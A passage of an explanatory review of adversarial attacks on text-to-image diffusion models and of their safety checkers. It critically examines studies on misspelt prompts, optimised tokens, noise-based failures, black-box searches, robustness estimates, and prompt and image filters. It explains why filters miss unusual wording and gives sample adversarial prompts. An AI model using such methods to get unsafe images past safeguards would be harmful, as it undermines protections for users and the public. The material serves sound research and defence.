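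Other prompts produced images that got the grammar wrong. Given "a cat drawing a flower", Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a drawing of a cat and a flower. It also merged objects, producing a corgi with a beak, similar to Du and colleagues' salmon-shaped feather. These prompts contain no nonsense strings or hidden edits, so an ordinary user could run into the same errors by accident.

DeepFloyd is a useful comparison because its encoder is T5-XXL instead of CLIP.

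| Source of confusion | Failed pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Failed pictures, DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Noun and verb | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Noun and adjective | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Subject and object | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| A word with strong visual associations | 73.3% | 38.6% |

The largest differences are in grammar, which fits the idea that CLIP encodes the things in a sentence but not how they relate. Actions improved least. When DeepFloyd failed on an action, it often generated all the right objects but deformed them, which suggests that its encoder captured the sentence's meaning but its denoiser could not render it. The two models differ in more than their encoders, so the table does not isolate the encoder's effect.

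DeepFloyd's better text encoder, T5, did not stop SAGE from finding other failures. SAGE succeeded in 52.1 per cent of its prompt searches on DeepFloyd, only eight points below its rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1. This result is relevant to newer models that also use T5, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, although DeepFloyd dates from 2023 and has a different denoiser. Outsiders can repeat the experiment on any current model with public weights, because the weights let them compute the gradients SAGE needs. A repeat would be most informative if it also measured how often the clean prompt fails.

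### An embedding that overrides the prompt

The second type uses a single optimised token embedding. One embedding, added to "A photo of a cat", made the model generate a car every time. Adding the word "car" instead would probably have given a cat and a car. Some embeddings were universal and forced the same object onto prompts about very different things.

The changed input's CLIP similarity was still higher to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the diffusion process and not the text encoder. That is possible, but the new token could also drastically change some of the separate vectors that the denoiser receives without moving CLIP's sentence vector much. The change to the sentence vector was also not always small, since average similarity to the clean prompt was 0.698 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

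The practical threat is limited because the embedding corresponds to no word, so an attacker can't type it into an image service. They would need to insert it into the model's internal computation.

### Failures caused by the starting noise

In the other two failure types, the prompt stays clean and only the noise changes. Some starting noise gives a distorted picture whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues found connected regions around such noise in which every sample they tried produced similar distortions. These distortions are closer to a failure of quality than anything in ATM, although SAGE searched for a low object score rather than for poor quality itself.

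Liu and colleagues argue that these regions could come up in normal use, because most of the noise passes statistical tests for a normal distribution. Only 12.7 per cent of the latents found on Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed the tests, against 75.0 per cent for plain projected gradient descent. However, the tests depend only on the values in the latent, not on their arrangement. Sorting the values in order would leave the test result unchanged, but a random generator would practically never produce the sorted noise. Liu and colleagues say they also obtained distorted pictures by random sampling, but give no rate for this type.

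They do give rates for the last type, in which the picture looks natural and has a fitting background but lacks the object. They chose five objects that SAGE had identified as fragile (an umbrella, a basketball, a car, a unicycle and an alp) and generated 5,000 pictures of each from random noise and the plain template. The object was missing in 2.7 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2 per cent from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5 per cent from GLIDE.

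These rates are higher than for typical objects because Liu and colleagues picked fragile ones, but they are still the baseline that any attack on the same objects has to beat. On GLIDE, a prompt about one of these objects could easily meet SAGE's 10 per cent threshold with no words changed, and if one failure in 100 tries were enough, nearly every clean prompt would count as an attack.

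## Experiments that see only the images, and statistical estimates of robustness

ATM and SAGE need the generator's weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), tests black-box attacks, which don't need them, and limits the attacker to the kinds of mistakes people make when they write.

| Error | What the attacker may do | "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" becomes |
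|---|---|---|
| Typo | Delete, insert, replace, swap or repeat a character, add a space, or change its case | "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky" |
| Look-alike | Replace a character with one of similar shape | "A rêd ball 0n green grass under a blue sky" |
| Sound-alike | Respell a word so that it sounds the same | "A read ball on green grass under a blue SKY" |

Gao and colleagues left out synonyms because replacing words tends to change a prompt's meaning. When they tried two word-replacement attacks from language research, "a white cat" became "a green cat", for which a picture of a green cat is the right response, and "a wooden chair" became "a wooden camera".

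Typos can also change the meaning, for example by turning "ball" into "bell", and a search that keeps the most damaging change will tend to keep such typos. Gao and colleagues don't describe a check like LEAF's to exclude typos that form a different word.

### Comparing two batches of pictures

One of the two main objectives is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between a batch of pictures from the clean prompt and a batch from the changed one. Gao and colleagues convert each picture to a feature vector with an image encoder such as CLIP's, and use the cosine between two vectors as the similarity $k$. If $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are the vectors for the clean and changed prompts, scaled to length one, the discrepancy simplifies to

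$$\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j u'_j \Bigr\rVert^2$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each vector has two entries and each prompt gets two pictures. The table gives the similarity of every pair.

| | Clean 1 | Clean 2 | Changed 1 | Changed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1: (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Clean 2: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Changed 1: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.8 |
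| Changed 2: (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The four clean-clean entries average 0.9, as do the four changed-changed entries, and the four clean-changed entries average 0.54. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.72. The short formula gives the same result from the two average vectors, (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). For comparison, a second clean batch with the vectors (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a squared discrepancy of 0.02 from the first.

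With this choice of similarity, the measure depends only on the average vectors. If a typo shifted half the pictures in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the shifts could cancel. A new background can also shift the average and raise the measure, even if the red ball is still there.

The other main objective is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two batches of numbers come from the same source. It first reduces each picture to one number, its CLIP similarity to the clean prompt. The attack then maximises a t statistic, which in its usual form is

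$$t = \frac{m - m'}{\sqrt{s^2/N + s'^2/N}}$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the mean scores for the clean and changed prompts, and $s$ and $s'$ are their standard deviations. Suppose three clean pictures score 26, 28 and 30, and three changed ones score 22, 24 and 26. The means differ by 4, both standard deviations are 2, and $t$ is 4/1.63, or about 2.4. This objective ignores changes that leave the match with the clean prompt intact, such as a new but equally fitting background.

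The same test could work with other scores. Gao and colleagues point out that a score for image quality would direct the search towards prompts that produce poor pictures, making it an attack on quality, but they did not try this.

They tried two objectives based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. One of them includes CLIP's embedding of the changed prompt, so the search can improve its score by disturbing that embedding without changing the picture. This objective performed poorly, as did random changes.

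### The greedy search and its results

The search first deletes each word of the prompt in turn, generates pictures from what remains, and ranks the words by how much their removal changes the pictures. Then it tries five random errors in the most important word and keeps the most damaging version. If the objective is still below a threshold, it moves on to the next word.

A ten-word prompt thus takes ten queries for the ranking and five for each word the attacker alters, where one query means generating a batch of pictures from one text. The reported averages of 12 to 21 queries per prompt are consistent with one or two altered words. Gao and colleagues subtract the ranking queries and report fewer than ten "true" queries, but an attacker would have to make the ranking queries too. If each query generates 15 pictures, the number they give for their evaluation, an attack takes about 185 to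 320 pictures.

They attacked Stable Diffusion with 400 prompts, 100 from each of four collections. ChatGPT wrote one collection, users of image generators wrote another, and the other two consist of image captions. The table gives averages over the four collections. The clean prompts had an average CLIP score of 27.3, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Objective | Error | Character edits | Queries | CLIP score after the attack | Human-rated success |
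|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Typo | 2.6 | 18.2 | 21.8 | 81.4% |
| Two-sample test | Look-alike | 2.1 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 82.1% |
| Two-sample test | Sound-alike | 5.3 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 81.6% |
| Mean discrepancy | Typo | 1.8 | 14.4 | 23.5 | 79.8% |
| Mean discrepancy | Look-alike | 1.3 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 80.6% |
| Mean discrepancy | Sound-alike | 3.9 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 76.8% |

The two objectives had different stopping thresholds, so these rows do not show which is better. The edit counts for sound-alike errors may exaggerate the change. CLIP's tokenizer converts all text to lower case, so turning "sky" into "SKY" counts as three edits but makes no difference to Stable Diffusion.

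For the last column, three people rated how well the pictures matched the clean prompt, and an attack counted as a success if the rating fell by more than one point. Success rates in the individual collections ranged from 70.1 to 86.2 per cent. The paper's text gives the rate as at least 75 per cent. This is true for the two-sample test but not for the mean discrepancy, where all three results on the user-written prompts are between 70 and 74 per cent.

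These rates need a baseline, but Gao and colleagues did not report how often the same people would see a drop of more than one point between two batches of images from the clean prompt, or after a random typo. They also removed from the total any prompt whose rating rose by more than one point after the attack, which can only increase the success rate.

The ratings also don't closely match the CLIP scores. On the ChatGPT prompts, the sound-alike attack with the mean discrepancy lowered the CLIP score by only 1.5 points, but people rated 80 per cent of the attacks successful. With the two-sample test, the score fell by 4.9 points, more than three times as much, but the success rate was only six percentage points higher. Either people notice damage that the CLIP score doesn't reflect, or the raters' standard for success is easy to meet.

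The algorithm has to search for harmful typos because many typos do no harm. Gao and colleagues altered important words by hand, relying on intuition, and found that many of the prompts still produced correct pictures. They take this as proof that their algorithm is useful. It is also a reason not to treat an 80 per cent success rate as the chance that a user's typo will spoil a picture.

### Encoder or denoiser

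Zhuang and colleagues, who devised the query-free attack, trace Stable Diffusion's weakness to its text encoder, as do Xia and colleagues. Gao and colleagues argue that their attack also exploits the denoising process. Every prompt attack has to change the embeddings, so the dispute is about whether a typo moves them a long way, which would be a weakness in the encoder, or the denoiser turns a small movement into a very different picture.

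To separate the two, Gao and colleagues designed two attacks. One minimises the similarity between the embeddings of the clean and changed prompts and ignores the pictures. The other moves the pictures away from the clean prompt but also rewards keeping the changed prompt's embedding close to the clean one. They ran both attacks with up to 80 per cent of the words altered. At each level of alteration, they averaged two CLIP scores, each on a scale up to 100. The text similarity compares the changed prompt with the clean one, and the picture score compares the pictures with the clean prompt. They then plotted the averages against each other and fitted a straight line for each attack.

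The paper's text is inconsistent about the slopes of these lines. It first says that the encoder attack has the steepest line and the denoising attack the shallowest, but then gives the slopes for typos on the ChatGPT prompts as 0.21 for the encoder attack and 0.46 for the denoising attack.

The numbers make sense if the slope is the loss in picture score for each point of text similarity lost. Clean prompts have a text similarity of 100 and a picture score of about 28, so the text similarity has much further to fall, and a slope well below 1 is what one would expect. Measured the other way round, the slopes would probably exceed 1. On this reading, losing 10 points of text similarity goes with a loss of 2.1 points of picture score in the encoder attack and 4.6 points in the denoising attack. This also fits the paper's conclusion that attacking the denoising process does more damage for the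 same change in the text's embedding. (The paper gives the largest gap between two such slopes as 0.15, although 0.46 − 0.21 is 0.25.)

Even with the slopes the right way round, the experiment cannot settle the dispute, because the difference between them comes largely from the two attacks' objectives. The denoising attack scores better when it damages the picture while keeping the text similarity high, so the search selects errors that make its line steep. The encoder attack lowers the text similarity whether or not it damages the picture, so its line will tend to be shallow.

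The text similarity also measures only part of what the encoder does, because it compares the sentence vectors and not the separate vectors for each position. A typo could leave the sentence vector almost unchanged but badly distort the vectors for "red" and "ball". Gao and colleagues would count that as an attack on the denoising process, although the error occurred in the encoder.

Their result does show, more narrowly, that some typos damage the picture a good deal while barely moving the sentence vector, so an attack or defence that relies only on this vector will miss them. The LEAF results also support this. The best evidence that the denoiser is at fault is still Du and colleagues' experiment, in which the mountain disappeared from the picture even when the encoder had processed the two nouns separately.

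A fairer experiment would measure how much typos change all the vectors that the denoiser receives, then apply random changes of the same size to those vectors and compare the damage. If the random changes did as much damage as the typos, the denoiser would be sensitive to changes in general. If they did much less, the direction in which the encoder moved the vectors would matter more.

### Searching for a chosen subject

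An attacker who wants a particular subject in the picture needs many more queries. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) searched for four-token strings that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate a chosen class of object. The search needs only a score for each prompt, which depends on the probability that an image classifier assigns to the target class in five generated pictures.

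Each of the four positions can hold any of about 50,000 tokens, which gives too many combinations to try. The search therefore works in the space of token embeddings, where similar tokens tend to lie close together. Each candidate consists of four vectors of 768 numbers. The method replaces each vector with the nearest permitted token, submits the resulting text to the generator, and uses the score to choose the next candidate. TuRBO, the better of the two search algorithms, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising candidates within a limited region around the best one. The region grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures.

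The table gives TuRBO's success rates. An attack succeeded if the classifier ranked the target class first for most of the five pictures. Broad classes, such as "wolf", cover several ordinary classes, such as "timber wolf".

| Permitted text | Ordinary classes | Broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Any four tokens | 18.5% | 42.0% |
| Four tokens, none closely linked to the target | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, placed before an unrelated prompt | 25.0% | 37.3% |

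The attack's success rate is higher when obvious words are forbidden because of how Maus and colleagues selected the classes. They tested 400 ordinary classes without restrictions, then chose 12 of those that had succeeded for the harder tasks. If those 12 are typical of the successful classes, about 11 per cent of ordinary classes (58.3 per cent of 18.5 per cent) would succeed at both stages.

Each search could use up to 5,000 prompts, or 10,000 when the tokens had to override an unrelated prompt. With five pictures per prompt, the limit was 25,000 or 50,000 pictures, although a search ended early if it stopped making progress. The cost is one reason Maus and colleagues did not test DALL-E 2. The other search algorithm, Square Attack, never overrode an unrelated prompt within the same limit.

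Some of the successful strings contain recognizable hints. "Pegasus yorkshire wwii taken", placed before "a picture of the ocean", produced aircraft, and "wwii" suggests warplanes. None of these tokens produced an aircraft on its own, so the combination mattered. The same small classifier guided the search and judged the results, and no people checked the success rates.

In *RIATIG*, Liu, Wu and colleagues have a more specific goal, to make the generator draw something like a target picture chosen from a photo collection. They start with an unrelated sentence and alter it using a genetic search. The search scores each candidate by the CLIP similarity between its picture and the target, and accepts a prompt only if its text embedding is far enough from that of the target's caption. It starts with 300 variants and continues with 50 per generation. The paper does not state how many generations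 it ran, but twenty would mean about 1,300 prompts, not counting the queries needed to find the important words.

The search succeeded for all ten prompts on DALL-E 2 and on Imagen, and on DALL-E mini for nine of ten, then 45 of 50 in a larger run. But Liu and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 search on an open imitation of the model and used the real service only to check the finished prompts. Their "Imagen" was also an unofficial version. A search counted as successful if another model matched the picture to the target's caption rather than to any of 99 random captions, which is fairly easy if the picture shows roughly the right scene.

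Many of the published prompts are also more closely related to the target than the method's aim suggests. For a picture of a clock flying in a blue sky, the search found "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe". Others include "a hoesse is standing on gra ss" and "a tran is passing through a villa ge". A person would read these as a clock, a horse and a train, so the generator has produced what the misspelt prompt describes. The search accepts them because the typos move CLIP's text embedding. This may help explain why RIATIG did so poorly in Zhang, Wang and Liu's comparison, where the rules excluded words related to the target.

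### How often a random typo does harm

All these searches look for the worst change they can find. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, estimate how often a random change does harm. Their measure, probabilistic robustness, is the chance that a random change which preserves the prompt's meaning leaves the distribution of pictures as it was:

$$R(x) = \sum_{x':\; s(\tau(x),\tau(x'))\,\ge\,\gamma} I\bigl[p(y\mid x') = p(y\mid x)\bigr]\,\Pr(x')$$

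Here $\tau$ is CLIP's text encoder, $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, and $\gamma$ is the lowest similarity at which a changed prompt still counts as having the same meaning. $\Pr(x')$ is the probability of drawing the change $x'$, and $I$ is 1 if the two distributions are equal and 0 otherwise. A robustness of 0.9 means that nine random changes in ten do no harm. (One passage in the paper calls $R$ the share of harmful changes, but the definition makes it the share of harmless ones.)

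The changes are single-character errors: an insertion, deletion, substitution, swap, or slip to a neighbouring key. They affect 10 or 20 per cent of the words, or one or two words in a ten-word caption.

ProTIP's similarity threshold will tend to make the generator look more robust than it is. ProTIP uses CLIP's text encoder to determine which changes preserve the prompt's meaning, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 also use a CLIP encoder to process the prompt. If a typo moves CLIP's embedding a long way, ProTIP discards it as a change of meaning, even when a person would easily recognise the word. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the encoder.

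### The test and its stopping rules

Nobody can check directly whether two distributions of pictures are equal, so Zhang and colleagues use a test much like the two-sample objective. They generate pictures from the clean and changed prompts, compute each picture's CLIP score against the clean prompt, and test whether the scores for the changed prompt are significantly lower. If so, the change counts as harmful.

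To generate fewer images, ProTIP checks the result up to five times as the batches grow. At each check it computes $z$, the drop in the mean score divided by the standard error of that drop.

| Check | Pictures per prompt so far | Harmless if $z$ is below | Harmful if $z$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.145 | 2.176 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.511 | 2.144 |
| 3 | 35 | 1.027 | 2.113 |
| 4 | 47 | 1.497 | 2.090 |
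| 5 | 59 | 2.071 | 2.071 |

If $z$ is 0.3 at the first check, the result is undecided and the generator draws more pictures. If $z$ is then 0.4 at the second check, the test stops and classifies the change as harmless. The thresholds for harm are higher than the $z$ of about 1.64 that a single test with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms would need, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

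When a change has no effect, the procedure needs an average of 45 pictures for the two prompts together. A single test with the same error rates would need about 77, so early stopping saves roughly 40 per cent. The paper claims a larger saving because it compares the number of pictures used when the procedure stops early with the maximum of 118, which only the repeated test requires.

A harmless verdict means only that the test did not detect a drop, whereas the definition requires the distributions to be equal. Zhang and colleagues designed the test to detect a drop of half a standard deviation 70 per cent of the time, so it misses 30 per cent of such drops and a larger share of smaller ones. Suppose 60 per cent of changes have no effect and 40 per cent cause a drop of exactly half a standard deviation. The test would pass 95 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, so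 the estimated robustness would be 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69 instead of 0.60. With many more pictures per prompt, the test would detect smaller drops and the estimate would fall. Robustness values from tests with different batch sizes are therefore not comparable.

### The confidence bound

A tester can try only some of the possible typos, so ProTIP puts a margin of error around the share of harmless changes. An ordinary margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires the tester to fix the number of changes in advance. ProTIP uses a wider one that remains valid if the tester checks the result after every change and stops as soon as it is good enough:

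$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \frac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\sigma)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of changes so far and $\sigma$ is the permitted chance of error. The model passes once the observed share of harmless changes minus $\varepsilon$ reaches a target, set at 0.8 in the main experiments. If 285 of 300 changes are harmless, the share is 0.95. At 95 per cent confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.14, so the lower limit is 0.81 and the model passes. The ordinary margin for 300 changes would be 0.08.

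Zhang and colleagues report that one prompt passed the 0.8 target after only 70 to 100 changes. This is impossible under the formula, because even if all 100 changes were harmless, the lower limit would be below 0.8 at any confidence level, and only 0.76 at 95 per cent. A pass at 95 per cent takes at least 146 changes, all harmless. The paper probably used base-10 logarithms where the theorem needs natural ones. Its appendix differentiates them as base-10, which would raise the lower limit for 100 harmless changes to 0.84. The reported passes are therefore less certain than the paper claims. The observed shares and comparisons between models tested with the same number of changes do not depend on the formula.

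The margin also covers only the choice of typos, not errors in the picture test. A 95 per cent confidence level therefore applies to the share of changes that would pass the test, not to the share that are harmless.

### What the estimates show

The most detailed example uses a single prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 10 per cent of the words altered. Of 400 random changes, 347 (87 per cent) were harmless. Results for 36 randomly chosen prompts are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues report the average number of changes that the test classified at each of the first four checks. The table gives the sums of these averages, assuming 400 changes per prompt, as in the detailed example.

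| Model, 10 per cent of words altered | Found harmful | Found harmless | Undecided before the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 103 (26%) | 266 (67%) | 31 (8%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 108 (27%) | 254 (64%) | 38 (10%) |
| SDXL-Turbo | 112 (28%) | 262 (66%) | 26 (7%) |

At least a quarter of random typos thus caused a detectable drop, though some of these detections will be false alarms. Results also varied widely between prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the test found an average of 121 harmless changes per prompt at the first check, with a standard deviation of 70.

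For the prompt shown in detail, version 1.4 was less robust than version 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the older model withstands such changes less well. The results over 36 prompts hardly support this, because the two versions differ on average by 12 harmless changes in 400, which is small compared with the variation between prompts. Doubling the share of altered words to 20 per cent lowered the featured prompt's robustness enough to miss the target.

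### Ranking the defences

Zhang and colleagues also used ProTIP to compare three tools that correct a prompt before it reaches the generator: the spelling correctors Autocorrect and Pyspellchecker, and the grammar corrector Gramformer. All three can make the generator more robust to random typos, and Autocorrect did best over 36 prompts. This method is useful for comparing defences because every tool faces the same kind of random error. A worst-case attack would need a new search against each tool, and a tool could appear robust only because the search failed to find a strong attack.

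The ranking applies to random misspellings, which spelling correctors are designed to fix. A corrector is unlikely to change "bell" back to "ball", because both are real words, and it may alter a name or invented word that the user intended. The comparison does not measure how much this harms clean prompts. Deliberate attacks can also avoid spelling errors. Liu and colleagues ran RIATIG's prompts through the commercial checker Grammarly, and 20 per cent passed, including "a fruit stand display with bananas and starlit skies", which contains no misspelt word.

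### The average case and the worst case

The same model can have a robustness near 0.7 and an attack success rate near 80 per cent. Suppose 26 per cent of random typos do harm, as on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If an attacker tries five typos and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is $1 - 0.74^5$, or 78 per cent. Gao and colleagues try five errors for each word they alter, starting with the most important word. The comparison is rough, because they judge success by human ratings while ProTIP uses a test on CLIP scores, and because the outcomes are not really independent, since many typos succeed on a fragile prompt. Still, much of their success rate could come from choosing the worst of several ordinary errors.

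The relevant figure depends on who makes the change. The average better reflects what happens when someone mistypes a word and submits the prompt once, although real typing errors, unlike ProTIP's, are not spread evenly over letters and words. The operator of an image service can also use it to estimate roughly how many pictures typos will spoil. A successful attack shows only that at least one harmful change exists.

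The average has the opposite weakness, because a rare change hardly affects it, however bad the result. If one in 500 random changes made an innocent prompt produce a violent picture and the rest did nothing, the robustness would be 0.998, and the model would meet almost any target. An attacker who found that change could use it repeatedly and share it with others.

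## Laboratory tests of safety checkers with out-of-distribution prompts

Safety checkers are meant to stop even the rare violent or sexual picture, which an average measure of robustness can miss. To judge how checkers cope with adversarial prompts, it helps to first know how often a generator produces unsafe pictures without an attack.

### Unsafe pictures without an attack

Four early text-to-image models were given four sets of prompts, and 14.56 per cent of the resulting images were unsafe, meaning sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. The figure depends on the mix of prompts, and one of the four sets came from the forum 4chan, so an ordinary user would not see the same rate.

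*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) introduced a test set called I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". It contains about 4,700 prompts by real users in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Stable Diffusion produces inappropriate images even from some prompts that mention nothing inappropriate. For three example prompts, 20, 60 and 80 per cent of the images were inappropriate. These figures are illustrations, not averages, and like the 14.56 per cent they describe older models.

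Open requests for harmful pictures succeed more often. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) gave harmful prompts to a range of Stable Diffusion models, and on average more than half of the pictures contained harmful content. By all of the study's criteria, 35.5 per cent were safe. Models from Hugging Face produced fewer harmful pictures than models from Civitai, a site where users share models they have retrained. The newest model tested, Stable Diffusion 3, was the safest. Someone who runs such a model at home without a checker can therefore often get harmful pictures by simply asking, so an adversarial prompt is useful only when a safeguard blocks the open request.

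I2P has become a standard test set, but its labels are a problem. Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 prompts for *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025). The annotators classed 36.3 per cent as safe or irrelevant to safety and another 35.1 per cent as copyright matters, a category I2P lacks. They classed 2.6 per cent as sexual content, compared with 17.7 per cent in the original labels.

The relabelling shows that I2P is a poor test for a prompt filter, because a filter that correctly passes a harmless prompt would be counted as missing a harmful one. However, some harmlessly worded I2P prompts still produce harmful images, so a prompt and its image can correctly receive different labels.

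### Why a filter and a generator disagree

A prompt filter and an image generator are separate models. Developers train the filter on sentences that people have labelled harmful or harmless, while the generator's text encoder learned from captions paired with pictures. When a prompt names a forbidden subject in ordinary wording, the filter usually gives it a high score, and the generator would produce a picture of that subject.

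Nothing makes them agree on unusual wording. In its simplest form, training a filter $f$ means solving

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x),\,h(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of training prompts, $h(x)$ is the label that people gave to prompt $x$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong score. The formula averages over $P$, so an out-of-distribution prompt, which $P$ would almost never produce, has almost no influence on the result. The filter still scores such a prompt, but training has done little to make that score correct.

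| | Filter passes the prompt | Filter blocks the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Generator would draw a safe picture | Correct | False alarm |
| Generator would draw an unsafe picture | Miss | Correct |

A filter can have a very low error rate on normal traffic and still be easy to get past, because attackers search for the cases it misses, while ordinary users run into them only by accident.

In a harmless example from 2022, DALL-E 2 drew birds from the made-up words "Apoploe vesrreaitais". If a service forbade pictures of birds, its list of banned words would not include them, and a classifier trained on English sentences about birds would have no basis for scoring them reliably.

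A second gap exists even when prompts are worded normally. The human label $h(x)$ describes the prompt rather than the image, so even a filter that reproduced these labels perfectly would pass an innocent I2P prompt that produces a violent image.

An image checker avoids both of these problems because it processes the picture, however odd the prompt was. It has a similar weakness of its own. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AdvI2I*, describe how the checker in Stable Diffusion works. An image encoder $V$ turns the finished picture $y$ into a vector, and the checker measures the cosine between this vector and a fixed set of concept vectors $C_j$. With a threshold $\tau_j$ for each concept, it blocks the picture if

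$$\max_j\bigl(\cos(V(y),C_j)-\tau_j\bigr) > 0$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the list contains one sexual concept, with the vector (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.7.

| Picture | Vector | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual scene | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | Blocked, correctly |
| Swimmers on a beach | (0.75, 0.66) | 0.75 | Blocked, a false alarm |
| Bloody scene | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.20 | Passed, a miss |

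Raising the threshold to 0.78 would let the swimmers through, but it would also let through any sexual picture that scored between 0.70 and 0.78. No threshold above 0.2 would catch the bloody scene, because nothing on the list resembles it.

An early test, cited in Zhang and colleagues' survey of attacks and defences, found that Stable Diffusion's safety checker mainly covered sexual content and did not flag bloody or disturbing pictures. Developers can add concepts to the checker's list, but only those they think of. A picture of a listed subject can also be so unusual that the encoder places it far from the concept vector, which is the same out-of-distribution problem with pictures instead of words.

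### Classes of attack on safeguards

The survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covers work up to June 2024, sorts attacks by the kind of safeguard they face. This section groups the same literature by the kind of prompt.

| Class | Access the attacker needs | Safeguard tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings: invented words or random tokens, alone or within a sentence | The model's weights in some studies, only inputs and outputs in others | Mostly prompt filters placed around Stable Diffusion |
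| Natural rewording: fluent text without openly forbidden terms | Usually only inputs and outputs | Mostly the undisclosed safeguards of services such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney |
| Tests after concept removal | The model's weights in nearly every study | The altered generator, without a prompt filter |

In a test after concept removal, no filter checks the prompt, so the attacker does not have to hide its subject. The success rate measures only how the altered generator responds, so a high rate does not show that the same prompt would work on a service that also checks the text.

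There is less evidence on filters than the number of papers suggests. The survey lists six automated attacks on prompt filters, all against Stable Diffusion, and only two were also tested against an image checker. Three of the six, the searches in Maus et al., in RIATIG, and in Zhang, Wang and Liu, used only harmless subjects and did not test whether a real safety filter would have stopped the prompt.

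All but four of the attacks on safeguards in the survey produce ungrammatical prompts; the other four use a large language model to write the text. Defenders can screen for the ungrammatical prompts, since text that looks like nonsense is easy to spot.

### Perplexity

The standard measure of how natural a text looks is perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of $T$ tokens,

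$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

Suppose a fluent phrase has four tokens with the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0025, or about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. A nonsense string with the probabilities 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000. A filter can block every prompt above some threshold between the two. (The survey by Zhang and colleagues states that a higher value means more natural text, but the reverse is true.)

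Zeng and colleagues tested this filter and three others against five published attacks, including a version of Zhuang and colleagues' query-free attack aimed at producing harmful content. The keyword filter looks for words on a list. The embedding filter measures how close a prompt is to forbidden concepts in a trained embedding space. The last filter uses a large language model to check for unsafe terms or meaningless strings. The table gives the average, lowest and highest success rates across the five attacks.

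| Filter | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 48–100% |
| Keyword | 28.4% | 0–64% |
| Embedding | 22.4% | 10–34% |
| Perplexity | 18.0% | 6–34% |
| Large language model | 8.8% | 2–20% |

Zeng and colleagues write that the perplexity filter reduced the attacks' success rate by about 58 per cent on average. That is a drop of 57.6 percentage points, from 75.6 to 18.0 per cent, so the filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded without it. It worked best on two attacks that build the whole prompt from optimised tokens, reducing their success rates from 98 and 100 per cent to 6 per cent. It was least effective against an attack that makes smaller changes and can produce quite readable sentences, whose success rate fell only from 48 to 28 per cent.

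The keyword filter's results show why one filter is not enough. It stopped every prompt from one attack, but a variant with the listed words removed succeeded 64 per cent of the time, the same rate as without a filter. The language model cut that variant's success rate to 2 per cent.

These reductions are probably larger than a service could count on, because the prompts came from attacks that were not designed to get past a perplexity filter. An attacker who expects such a filter can require fluent text, as Du and colleagues did in ATM, though the attack then succeeds less often. The comparison also doesn't show what share of ordinary prompts each filter would block, so it is hard to say which is best. Many users write prompts as lists of subjects, artists and styles, and a language model may assign such lists nearly as low a probability as nonsense. Zeng and colleagues also had a reason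 to stress how easily text filters stop these prompts, because their paper presents an attack that uses altered pictures instead.

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a prompt's wording is. It helps catch nonsense, but it misses forbidden subjects described in fluent English. It would pass an open request for a violent picture as readily as a disguised one, so a separate check has to judge what the prompt asks for.

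### What JailbreakDiffBench tested

JailbreakDiffBench compares such tools on a common set of prompts and counts false alarms as well as misses. Jin and colleagues assembled 15,750 prompts.

| Prompts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10,000 | DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts |
| Harmful | 3,750 | I2P, 4chan, DiffusionDB, Civitai, online forums and two earlier attack studies |
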